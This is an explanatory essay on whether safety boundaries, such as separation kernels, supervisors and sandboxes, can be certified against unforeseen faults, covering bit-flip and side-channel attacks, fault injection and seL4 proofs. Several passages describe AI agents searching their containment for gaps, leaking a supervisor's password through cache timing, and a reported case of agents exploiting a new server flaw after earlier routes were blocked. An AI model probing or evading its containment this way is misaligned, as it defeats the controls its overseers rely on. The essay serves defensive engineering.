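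Assuming that a computer can fail in any way, rather than only by stopping cleanly, does not always give the safer system, because the extra computers it requires can also fail. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) gives an example in which each computer fails once in five years on average and a mission lasts ten hours. Four computers that can survive any single failure have about a 3 in 10 million chance of failing during the mission. For two computers that can survive only a clean stop, the chance is about 5 in 10 million if 99.9% of failures are clean stops, and about 1 in 10 million if 99.99% are.

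At 99.9%, adding a third computer to the pair so that the system survives two clean stops raises the risk to about 7 in 10 million, because three computers could now fail in a way the design does not allow for.

### Powell's formula

Powell relates assumption coverage, the probability that a set of assumptions holds, to the safety of the real system as follows:

P(property holds) = P(property holds if the assumptions do) × P(assumptions hold) + ε

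The last term, ε, is the probability that the assumptions fail and the property holds anyway, which is a matter of luck.

Suppose the hospital's supervisor has a one in a billion chance of letting a forbidden command through in a year, as long as every fault that occurs is in its fault model. Suppose also that the coverage, the probability that this condition holds all year, is 0.999. If any fault outside the model would make the supervisor fail, its chance of failing is about one in a thousand, a million times worse than its designers' target. Making it a thousand times more reliable against the listed faults would hardly change this, but raising the coverage to 0.9999 would reduce the chance of failure to about one in ten thousand.

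To bring the total down to two in a billion, the supervisor would have to survive all but one in a million of the cases where its assumptions fail, and it could not do that by luck. If an assessor had evidence that it would survive them, the designers could add those faults to the fault model.

Designers can still prepare for faults outside the model. Rushby describes a "never give up" mode for a car with a computer at each wheel. If the computers lose contact with one another, each keeps trying to regain it. Meanwhile, any computer that still receives the pedal signal brakes according to it, and any that doesn't releases its brake. Designers can't guarantee that this will work. If they could, they should have included those faults in the fault model.

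The coverage figure is hard to justify. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll, an engineer at the avionics maker Honeywell, estimates that a designer halfway through a 40-year career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. Safety requirements often allow a failure only once in 10 million to a billion hours. Designers who call a failure "not credible" may therefore mean only that they have not seen it in those 5,000 hours. They also see few of the failures that occur, because most are temporary and the unit works again when tested.

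NASA avoids the word "credibility" because it is easy to abuse. Designers who leave a type of failure out of the model must show that its consequences are mild, or that its consequences and probability together make the risk low enough. With rare exceptions, they must still include it in the reliability calculation, so that managers can see the risk they are accepting. This is stricter than letting designers ignore any failure they judge not credible, but it still applies only to failures they have thought of.

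### Unexpected sizes and routes

Real faults have fallen outside fault models because of their size, route or type, or because of how they combined with other conditions. A component can also search for a fault that its designers missed.

A fault can be unforeseen because it is larger or smaller than expected. Ariane 5's horizontal speed was too large for the 16 bits that had been enough on Ariane 4. In Generic Issue 142, the voltages were below the maximum credible fault, but some isolators leaked more at those voltages than at the maximum. Unexpected size is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, because testers who know which quantity matters can cover a wider range in smaller steps.

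Faults that spread by unexpected routes are harder to test for. Driscoll describes a military system with three redundant sets of electronics in separate aluminium trays. A capacitor exploded in one tray, and sharp pieces of its plastic case went through the other two trays and disabled their electronics. The trays shared no circuit that could have carried this fault, but they were close together.

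In another of his cases, a customer wanted to stop faults from spreading between two boxes. The customer assumed that a faulty signal would be stuck at a constant value, and put transformers in the links to block it. A signal did get stuck during a laboratory test, but the chip driving the transformer treated the steady current as a short circuit and repeatedly switched itself off and back on. This turned the constant signal into one that alternated 174,000 times a second, which a transformer passes easily. Driscoll's team had distrusted the assumption and put a filter in the second box. Without the filter, the signal could have disabled that box.

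Software faults can also surface in unexpected places. Driscoll describes a program in which routine B began to misbehave after a small change to routine A. The cause was routine C, which nobody had changed and which engineers had tested with every possible input. C's programmer numbered the bits in a word from 0, but the compiler numbered them from 1, so a command meant for bit 0 changed a bit 4,095 words away. That bit had been unused until the change to A shifted B's instructions onto it. The processor had memory protection, but its smallest protected block was too large to separate the shared data from the two routines.

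### Unexpected kinds: bit flips and leaks

Memory protection depends on programs changing only the memory they write to. In 2014 researchers showed that in ordinary memory chips, heavy use of one row of cells could change bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. If the warehouse vehicle stores its deceleration as a whole number, flipping a single bit can turn 2 (00010 in binary) into 18 (10010), and the braking checker would brake too late. The telemetry program could cause this without requesting a forbidden address, so the memory management unit would not block it.

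Graphics processors, which run most large neural networks, seemed safe from bit-flip attacks until 2025. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000 card. In five image-recognition models, a single flipped bit could cut accuracy by 56 to 80%. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips to let an ordinary program on the card take over the whole computer, even when the circuit that restricts the card's access to main memory was active. A supervisor running on that computer would also have lost its protection.

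Nvidia's main recommendation was to turn on error correction, which repairs one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detects two. Error correction can slow a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. It is commonly off by default on cards with this type of memory, according to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026).

Error correction has its own fault model, in which no block has more than two flipped bits. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) showed that this assumption could fail as well. Its attack produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the 2025 work, and 377,552 on another GPU model. With error correction off, tests on four cards found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. With it on, the attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour on average, and an ordinary program could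 still gain privileges it should not have had.

All these results are for cards with GDDR6 memory. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers also tested newer cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 but could not compromise them. As of the GPUBreach paper, nobody had demonstrated such an attack on the high-bandwidth memory used in large AI servers either. This is only modest reassurance, because nobody had demonstrated one on GDDR6 before 2025.

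Other faults reveal data without changing it. Processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces of the work can remain in its cache. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that let a program infer data it had no permission to read. Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. By then, chips had used speculative execution for about two decades.

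A leak of this kind would not matter much to the braking checker, since its stored deceleration is not a secret. But the hospital's supervisor holds the passwords. If it shared a processor with the agent, the agent could learn a password and bypass the supervisor, even if the tables of permitted addresses were all correct.

### Combinations that split healthy computers

On 13 May 2008, workers were loading fuel aboard a Space Shuttle for mission STS-124 when one of its four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later, a second computer disagreed with all the rest. During troubleshooting, the remaining two also disagreed with each other. According to NASA's *Test Stories*, the fault was a cracked diode in a separate box that sent data to all four computers, none of which was faulty.

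The crack made the diode behave like a capacitor, which weakened and shortened some of the signals. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, as receivers always do. These differences were harmless while the signals were strong, but when the signals were weak, some receivers could read a bit that others missed, so the computers received different messages from the same wire.

Driscoll defines a Byzantine fault as one that presents different symptoms to different observers. The name comes from a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on an attack when some of them may be traitors. Redundancy does not help against such a fault if the computers respond by excluding one another. NASA says the shuttle's four computers were enough to tolerate it, but their procedures for handling disagreement were badly designed. The fault was outside the design's fault model, but by 2008 other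 engineers had known about the problem for decades. More than 25 years earlier, a technician had fitted the wrong resistor to a shuttle data line in a laboratory, and the four computers had split two against two.

Kopetz gives the example of a car whose computer sends a brake command to all four wheels with a voltage or timing just outside its specification. The wheels differ slightly in which signals they accept, so the two on the left may brake while the two on the right do not, and the car turns. Neither response violates the specification, which defines the signals a wheel must accept but not what it must do with one just outside the limits.

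### What fault injection can measure

Engineers can cause faults deliberately and count how many get past the defences. They have done this extensively with the time-triggered architecture, a network for cars and aircraft in which every computer transmits in a fixed time slot and guardian circuits enforce the schedule.

In the bus layout, all the computers share a cable and each has a guardian beside it. Researchers bombarded one controller chip with heavy ions, which changed bits in it at random. In some runs the chip sent messages slightly too early or too late, and the guardian did not stop them. Computers with slightly fast clocks accepted an early message that those with slower clocks rejected, so the network divided into two groups that stopped communicating. The network had a way to recover from such a split, but in several tests the damaged chip kept transmitting and divided the remaining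 computers again until the whole system failed.

In the star layout, every computer connects to a central hub that contains the guardian. If a message is badly timed, the hub can block it for everyone, so the receivers cannot disagree about it. Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues repeated the ion experiments in this layout, along with others in which software inserted the faults (*Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture*, 2003). No faults spread between computers in the star layout, though some had in the bus layout.

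Kopetz summarises the timing results from several projects. With no guardian, a computer fell silent about 50 times for each time it failed in some other way. With a local guardian beside the computer, the ratio was about 1,000 to 1, and with a guardian in the hub, no other kind of failure occurred. An engineer who assumed that failed computers fall silent would have been right about 98% of the time without a guardian and 99.9% with a local one. Both figures are too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

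If n injected faults all stay contained, the escape rate for such faults may still be above zero, but we can be 95% confident that it is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials with no escapes, and one in a billion takes about three billion. Kopetz mentions millions of injection experiments, run over more than ten years across several projects and techniques.

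These statistics apply only to faults like the injected ones. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) recommends choosing faults at random from those expected in service and running the system under a realistic workload. The experiments give the probability that the defences contain a fault once it has occurred. To work out how often a fault will escape, engineers also need to know how often faults occur. If a chip suffers a fault every 1,000 hours and the defences contain 99.9% of faults, one will escape every million hours on average.

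Fault injection can also disprove an assumption, as the ion experiments did with the belief that a local guardian would contain every timing fault. Nobody had to imagine a message sent slightly early for the experiments to work, so random radiation can reveal effects that are missing from the fault model. It cannot reveal every cause, because a test that changes bits inside a chip would not have found a technician's wrong resistor or an exploding capacitor.

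### A component that searches for a gap

A diode's past failure rate helps to predict its future failures, but an AI agent can look for weaknesses in the system around it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a new flaw in a package server after staff had blocked the functions the agents had exploited before.

Suppose one in ten million of the requests the hospital's agent could make would get a forbidden command past the supervisor. If the agent made 1,000 randomly chosen requests a day, it would take about 27 years on average to find one. But an agent that learns from each refusal might need only a few hundred attempts. The fraction of possible requests that would get through is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to the danger.

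The work on bit flips gives some idea of how much the number of faults found depends on the searcher. According to figures Lin and colleagues collected, four earlier attacks on the A6000 produced between 16 and 758 flips per gigabyte. Their own attack produced 114,488 on the same model of card. Individual cards vary, but most of the increase seems to come from what human researchers learned about the hardware in little more than a year. An engineer who had treated the earlier figures as the card's failure rate would have underestimated it by a factor of at least 150.

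Designing for arbitrary failures removes the need to guess how an agent will behave, even if it does something clever. But Rushby's formula still limits how many computers may fail, and assumes that they fail independently. If four agents are copies of one model, they may all look for the same gap, and they may help one another. Digital signatures reduce the number of computers needed only if a faulty one cannot obtain another's key. The formula also concerns only whether the computers agree, and they can agree on a harmful command.

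Past frequencies still have some predictive value if the agent, its tasks and its tools stay the same. If one version has handled a million tasks without getting past the boundary, that record is evidence about the next million. The evidence is weaker if the agent keeps notes or shares them with other copies, because later attempts can then build on earlier ones.

A more capable version of an agent is a different source of faults. Using the earlier version's record to predict its behaviour is like testing an isolator at 120 volts and then connecting it to a supply of unknown voltage. Steady growth in capability would not make extrapolation reliable, since a trend drawn through the first four bit-flip results would have predicted the fifth poorly. Training can also make an agent look for ways round a refusal more or less often.

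A breach of the boundary by a weak version of an AI system is better evidence about stronger versions than a failed attempt is. If the weak version got through, a stronger one probably could too if it tried, unless somebody has closed the gap. If the weak version failed, there may have been no gap, or it may not have been good enough to find one, and we can't tell which from its record.

For a component that searches, it is safer to estimate the probability that the boundary has a gap than the rate at which the component has found gaps so far. Littlewood and Rushby similarly asked whether a simple checker was perfect instead of how often it failed. The probability that the boundary has no gap is the same for every version of the agent, as long as nobody changes the boundary or what the agent can reach.

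## What a mathematical proof of separation establishes

A mathematical proof would be the best evidence that a boundary has no gap. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, but a proof can cover every input, including those an AI agent might find by searching. A proof is feasible only if the boundary is small and engineers can define exactly what it must do.

### A kernel that imitates separate machines

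Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, argued that designers of secure operating systems were wrong to make the kernel enforce one rule everywhere, typically that information must never pass from secret files to less secret ones. Some ordinary services could not work under this rule. For example, a print service that handled secret files could not delete less secret ones after printing them, because a deletion can carry information. Designers therefore exempted such programs from the rule, which made each of them part of the trusted base. Nobody had worked out what to prove about the kernel and the exempt programs together.

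Rushby proposed designing the system as if each component had its own computer, with cables only between components that need to communicate. A separation kernel makes one computer behave like that collection of machines, and does nothing else. Particular components enforce the rules about secrecy, such as a program that checks outgoing messages. That program needs no special powers, because it has the only cable leading out.

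An early separation kernel, built at a British government laboratory, took about 5,000 words of memory. It gave each partition fixed memory and devices, and it banned DMA. It did no scheduling, so each program ran until it yielded the processor. That was acceptable in a device with a single job, but it would not be on the warehouse vehicle, where the braking checker needs a guaranteed time slot.

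### Noninterference

The property to prove is noninterference, which means that what one partition observes is the same whatever another partition does, except through declared channels. Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, gives the original version, which has no exceptions. If partition u must not influence partition v, then for every sequence of instructions w:

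O(S(w), v) = O(S(P(w, u)), v)

S(w) is the state of the machine after it has run the instruction sequence w. P(w, u) is w with all of u's instructions removed, and O(s, v) is the part of state s that v can observe. Removing u's instructions must not change what v can observe.

Suppose u is the vehicle's telemetry program and v is the braking checker. Both get the speed from a kernel routine that averages the last n readings of the wheel sensor, and the kernel keeps n in a single variable. The checker needs the latest reading, so n starts at 1. The telemetry program then sets n to 20 to get a smoother graph.

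The vehicle has accelerated steadily from rest to 2 metres per second, and its last 20 readings run from 0.1 to 2.0. In the sequence w, telemetry sets n to 20 and the checker then requests the speed. The checker gets the average of those readings, 1.05 metres per second, instead of the 2 it would get without telemetry's instruction, so it would brake too late. The two sides of the equation differ, so the property fails.

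The telemetry program makes a permitted request, and the kernel changes the variable. Memory protection would not prevent this, because the program never writes outside its own memory.

The equation also rules out useful communication. The checker has to report its status to the telemetry program, so what telemetry observes depends on the checker. Di Vito considered adding exceptions to the formula, but warned that they might allow too much.

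Rushby's solution is to cut the declared channels and then test for complete isolation. Suppose the checker writes its status to a shared variable s, which telemetry reads. For the proof, the checker writes to s1 and telemetry reads s2, which cuts the channel. If the partitions are now isolated, s was the only channel between them. Here the proof fails because both partitions still use n, so the undeclared variable is found. Giving each partition its own n solves the problem.

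### Covering every behaviour

There are infinitely many sequences w, but Rushby reduces the task of checking them to six conditions on single steps, two for the processor and four for devices. One condition is that when the kernel carries out an operation for telemetry, the checker's view of the machine must not change. Changing the shared n breaks this condition in one step. If every operation meets the conditions from every possible state, so does any sequence of operations, however long.

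The proof also doesn't require a list of the telemetry program's faults. The instructions in w could come from a programming error, or from an AI agent that has searched for a month for a way through. The proof covers both because it assumes nothing about the program except that it runs on this processor under this kernel. Fault injection, by comparison, gives evidence only about faults like the injected ones.

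The proof removes the fault model for the untrusted partition only. The kernel and the hardware still need one.

### seL4

The best-known kernel with such a proof is seL4. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, seL4's developers completed the main proof on 29 July 2009, making it the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that extended to its code. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic.

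Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the original proof took 200,000 lines to verify 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The work took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, put the proof effort at about 20 person-years. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines.

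The effort of verification rises with roughly the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times as much work. Airlock's supervisor runs on a complete Linux kernel, which nobody could have verified by hand at that rate.

The 2009 proof shows that the kernel's C code meets its specification. Later proofs show that the specification protects integrity (no program can change data without authority) and confidentiality (no program can read data without authority). Automatic tools prove that the compiled code matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

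According to the caveats published with seL4, the information-flow result is intransitive noninterference between adequately configured programs. "Intransitive" means that two permissions do not combine to create a third. For example, letting the planner influence the checker and the checker influence the brakes does not by itself allow the planner to influence the brakes directly.

An older version of those caveats listed only one 32-bit Arm platform with the full set of proofs. In 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm. To guarantee the checker its slot, the vehicle would also need a version of seL4 that can limit each program's processor time. Proofcraft proved that version correct on RISC-V processors the same year, but still had to port the proof to Arm.

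Proving a kernel correct does not guarantee that deadlines will be met, because engineers also need to know how long the kernel's own operations can take. Heiser says his group has recently re-established this timing analysis for open-source RISC-V cores.

The proofs cover only one processor core, though work on proofs for several cores is in progress. If the planner ran at the same time on another core or a graphics processor, the proofs would not cover its competition for memory.

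### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the results depend:

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and start it in the right state |
| Hardware | It behaves as the model predicts, within its operating conditions and without tampering |
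| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, so they do not affect its behaviour |
| The kernel's own memory accesses | The developers identified all the conditions for memory to behave normally |
| DMA devices | They are absent or do not misbehave |
| Hidden channels | The model includes every way information can flow |

The last assumption applies only to confidentiality, and the Foundation knows it is false. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but only for the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

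The system's designers also have to configure it correctly. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that downloading seL4 does not give a user a verified kernel, because only some configurations have proofs. Even a verified kernel isolates programs only if the designers distribute access rights properly and the system starts up with those rights.

### Time protection

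A processor's instruction set defines what each instruction computes but, by design, not how long it takes. The original proofs used a model at this level, so they could not rule out leaks through timing.

Suppose the hospital's agent and its supervisor take turns on one processor. The agent fills the cache with its own data. When the supervisor runs, it pushes out some of that data, and which data may depend on a password it is handling. The agent then rereads its data and times each access. The slow accesses reveal which parts of the cache the supervisor used, although the agent never accessed forbidden memory.

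*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains how time protection closes such channels. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the large caches. It cannot divide the small caches and prediction circuits inside a core, so it resets them each time it switches partitions. The time this takes can vary, so the kernel waits until a fixed moment before starting the next partition. For example, if a switch takes between 10 and 40 microseconds, the next partition always starts after 40.

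Closing these channels requires hardware that can reset the processor's internal state. Researchers found that the x86 and Arm processors they tested had no way to reset some of that state, so some channels could not be closed. Cheshire, a RISC-V design, now has an instruction that resets the state inside the core and waits until a set time.

The proof for time protection is unfinished. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reported that work on the kernel's abstract model was still in progress in September and that the C code would follow. The first plan was to record every memory address the kernel accessed, but this broke more than 685 existing proofs. The new plan is to prove that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses.

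This work initially covers only partitions that do not communicate. One-way communication through shared memory is harder, because a receiver can push some of the sender's data out of the cache just by reading a message. The sender can detect the resulting delay, so information leaks from the receiver back to the sender. Copying messages between separate buffers prevents this.

Proofs can also cover time slots, which the vehicle's braking checker needs even though it has no secrets to leak. SRI International's *Formally Verified Hardware Encapsulation Mechanism for Security, Integrity, and Safety* (2002) describes a proof that a design based on an avionics processor separates both memory and time slots. The proof involved 900 smaller proofs.

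### Proofs written by AI

Language models could greatly reduce the work of writing proofs. An earlier project using GPT-4 proved 27.06% of a sample of 340 seL4 theorems. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, with about 7 billion parameters, to write proofs together with explanations, and it proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. It also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three other security projects.

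The two seL4 samples differ, so the improvement is not exactly 24.61 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues kept the test proofs out of their own training data, but seL4's proofs have been public since 2014, and the model they started from may already have been trained on some of them. People had also already stated and proved the theorems, and proving such theorems again is easier than deciding what to prove about a new kernel.

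In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models failed to prove a sample seL4 theorem after about a minute of reasoning. They recognised the context but misused one of the project's specialised proof commands. A single theorem is little evidence about what current models can do, especially with more time and feedback from the proof checker.

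A model that writes an invalid proof does little harm, because Isabelle rejects it. But Isabelle cannot check whether a theorem describes the property that users need, so people still have to read the specification and the assumptions carefully, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

### When the proof is valid and the boundary fails

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes two flaws that affected verified configurations. In one, the kernel failed to keep a processor register separate when it switched between certain programs, so with precise timing, one program could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The register was an undeclared shared variable, like n on the warehouse vehicle. The proofs did not cover this flaw because they assume that switching between programs works correctly.

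The other flaw let a program crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on memory no longer in use. The proofs also assume that cache maintenance is correct. Only programs with unusually broad rights could cause the crash, but on the vehicle a kernel crash would stop the braking checker.

The hardware can also depart from its model, as when heavy memory use flips bits or speculative execution leaks data. *seL4 as a CPU Driver* (2024), a talk by researchers who want to derive the proof's assumptions from actual hardware, argues that a modern chip is a network of processors running untrustworthy firmware. It is unrealistic to assume that every DMA device on such a chip behaves well. Designers can restrict each device's memory access with a separate circuit, but that circuit and its settings then become part of the trusted base.

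A configuration can also declare a channel that should not exist. Slides from NICTA (2012), the Australian research organisation where seL4 began, show a configuration file that lets a program called Alice write to a shared object and Bob read from it. They also give a theorem that the start-up program sets up the system the file describes. If an engineer mistakenly gives the telemetry program write access to the checker's settings in the file, the start-up program will grant that access, and every theorem will still hold.

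Finally, the proved property may not be the one the system needs. Sison points out that programmers rely on the behaviour described in seL4's manual, but nobody has proved that the specification matches all those descriptions. His group is now proving that it matches some of them. Heiser adds that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect, because those expectations are informal.

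Noninterference does not restrict what passes through a declared channel. In Rushby's 1981 example, an encryption device has to send some message headers around the encryption unit, so a small program called a censor inspects what is sent that way. A separation kernel can guarantee there is no other way around, but the censor may still let disguised data through. The hospital's supervisor has the same role as the censor, because the agent is allowed to send it requests. CaMeL's guarantee has a similar limit, because an e-mail that cannot change the plan can still supply a wrong address. In OpenAI's July incident, the package server was a permitted destination, so a verified kernel beneath the sandbox would still have delivered the agents' requests to it.

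### Is a short list of assumptions enough?

The seL4 Foundation replies that assumptions are not defects. They reduce what people must examine to trust a system from many thousands of lines of code to a few specific items. In Powell's formula, a proof brings the probability that separation holds, given the proof's assumptions, close to one. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether those assumptions hold, so engineers can concentrate their reviews and tests on the assumptions.

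The list is guaranteed to be complete for the kernel's C code. *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, explains that the proof fails if any part is missing, so each C function has either a proof or an explicit assumption.

The two flaws in verified configurations support the Foundation's case, because both were in areas the list had marked as unproved. A later release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover, and the AI company Anthropic reported some of the flaws that release fixed. But both of the July flaws had been present in every earlier version on 32-bit Arm, so publishing the assumptions had not been enough to get someone to test them thoroughly.

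The items on the list also differ greatly in how much they cover. A reviewer can read 340 lines of assembly code in a few days, but the assumption that the hardware works correctly covers an entire processor, whose detailed design the manufacturer may keep secret. The Foundation acknowledges that Isabelle does not check whether the developers found every necessary condition for the kernel's memory accesses, so users have to trust the developers on that.

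## Whether a boundary can be certified against unforeseen faults

An assessor certifying the warehouse vehicle's boundary might claim only that it passed specified tests, such as keeping the braking checker on schedule while testers overloaded the planner. A stronger claim would be that the boundary withstands every fault in a stated fault model, perhaps one covering any behaviour by the telemetry program and any single flipped bit. The strongest would be that the boundary's failure rate from all causes is below some bound, such as one failure in a million hours.

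Only the claim about the failure rate covers unforeseen faults. If an exploding capacitor disabled the brakes and the vehicle ran someone over, the two weaker certificates would still be accurate.

A sceptic can argue that nobody is entitled to make the strongest claim:

1. Certification needs evidence.
2. Engineers gather all their evidence under a fault model.
3. Nothing bounds the probability of faults outside that model.
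4. Therefore, no certificate can cover unforeseen faults.

In terms of Powell's formula, the sceptic denies that anyone can justify a figure for assumption coverage.

The evidence for certification is often indirect. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall their earlier summary of the guidance for airborne software, which some people called a caricature. They had said that the guidance demanded a very low failure probability, that nobody could prove a system had achieved it, and that authorities therefore settled for another, insufficient method. That method was to check that developers had followed good practices, which presumably do prevent some unforeseen faults. But Littlewood and Strigini found that even users of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, could not agree on how reliable a system can be assumed to be if its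 makers followed the recommended practices.

### Removing the path

Some evidence does not depend on a list of faults, because it shows that there is no path for a fault to cross the boundary, whatever its cause. Optical fibre does not conduct electricity, so an engineer who relies on it need not know whether a dangerous voltage would come from lightning, a dropped spanner or sabotage. A one-way link protects the sender from anything that goes wrong in the receiver's software. A noninterference proof for partitions covers every sequence of instructions that the untrusted program could run.

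Engineers still have to list the possible paths, and that list can also be incomplete. Suppose the braking checker has its own computer and sends its status to the telemetry program over a one-way link. A short circuit in the telemetry computer could drain the battery they share. The telemetry computer could also overheat the compartment, or its radio could interfere with the cable from the laser sensor. A technician might plug the same infected laptop into both machines. The Slammer worm entered the Davis-Besse plant through a contractor's connection.

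The paths across a boundary can be very obscure. In 2015 researchers at Ben-Gurion University made two unconnected computers exchange data through heat, at up to eight bits an hour. An attacker who already controlled both machines could use this to leak a short password overnight, but it would not endanger a braking checker, which does not act on its temperature readings.

A list of the paths by which one machine can affect another is easier to complete than a list of faults. Any influence has to travel as electricity, radiation, heat or movement, or through people who handle both machines. Engineers can test for each of these, but they cannot prove that they have found everything. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider it reasonable to assume that electrically isolated processors suffer hardware failures independently,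 but say that nobody can prove or test this. They do not consider it reasonable to assume that design flaws cause failures independently.

Designers also can't remove a path that has to carry something useful, such as the agent's requests to the hospital's supervisor.

### Counting failures from every cause

A record of real service can, in principle, bound the probability of faults outside the model, contrary to the sceptic's claim that nothing does. A vehicle that has worked for a year has been exposed to whatever faults occurred that year, including any that nobody had foreseen.

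Suppose the boundary fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of lasting n hours without failure is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λ is 3/n. If it runs for n hours without failing, we can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. The same rule applies to tests with injected faults, but the bound from real service covers failures from every cause.

| Claimed bound on failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
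|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Testing can support modest reliability claims. A maker with 1,000 vehicles could support a claim of one failure in a million hours within four months. But the airliner target of one failure in a billion hours is out of reach in practice. Butler and Finelli add that critical systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

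The airliner target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that meets it still has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems. Some requirements have become stricter since then. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that a proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B.

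A long record without accidents can be weaker evidence of safety than it appears. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an Airbus A330 that landed in Taipei on 14 June 2020. All three of its primary flight control computers failed at almost the same time at touchdown, which disabled the thrust reversers, the automatic brakes and the panels that help to slow the aircraft. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without a known failure of this kind. By the 3/n rule, that record showed only that the failure rate was probably below one in 2.9 million flights, and a single failure is consistent with that limit.

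### Shortcuts that bring the fault model back

Fixing each bug as it is found and extrapolating the improvement can still take far too long to establish a strict bound. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Rare bugs may also make up a large share of the total. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

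Adding backups does not solve the problem unless they fail independently, and showing that takes just as long. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 separately written programs processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year's test would probably show no joint failure. If an engineer then assumed independence, they would claim a failure rate of about 3 in 100 million per hour, which is more than 300 times too low. An engineer could make the same mistake with nested sandboxes by multiplying the failure rates of layers that one agent can study and attack together.

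Faster testing is more promising. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 days of testing could show that a function meets a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, if the function acts only once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test. They set this case aside because they were studying real-time systems, and systems this slow do not usually count as real-time. A hospital supervisor's emergency restore function might qualify if each test could be that quick. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

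Cheap computing also allows developers to run thousands of simulated copies. If 10,000 emulators each ran 100 times faster than real time, they would complete three billion hours in 125 days. Littlewood and Strigini say the main doubt then becomes whether developers can trust the test equipment and the program that decides which answers are correct.

Simulated hours count only towards faults that the simulator's makers knew how to simulate, so the result still depends on a fault model. For example, a simulated chip has no real memory cells for heavy use to disturb, and no technician will fit the wrong resistor to it. Only hours in real service cover all causes, and those hours accumulate slowly.

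Even those hours count as evidence only if somebody notices the failures. A vehicle that hits a shelf leaves visible damage, but a supervisor that leaks a password may still appear to be working perfectly.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

The 3/n rule uses only the record. Bayesian methods also use what the assessor believed beforehand, for example because of a proof or a design review. But an assessor can get almost any answer by choosing convenient beliefs. Conservative Bayesian methods therefore require only the few beliefs that the assessor can defend, and assume the worst case for everything else.

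Suppose the assessor believes with probability p that the boundary has no gap at all, and refuses to guess how often it would fail if it had one. After n hours without failure, the chance of another n hours without failure is:

(p + (1 − p)e^(−2λn)) / (p + (1 − p)e^(−λn))

Here λ is the failure rate of a boundary with a gap, and the assessor chooses the λ that makes this prediction worst. That value is intermediate, because with a very high λ the boundary would almost certainly have failed already, and with a very low λ the next n hours would be safe anyway. If p, the probability that there is no gap, is 50%, the worst rate is about 0.9 failures per n hours, and the chance of another n hours without failure is at least 83%. This guarantee rises to 98.7% if p is 95% and falls to 48% if p is 10%. If p is zero, there is no guarantee, however long the record.

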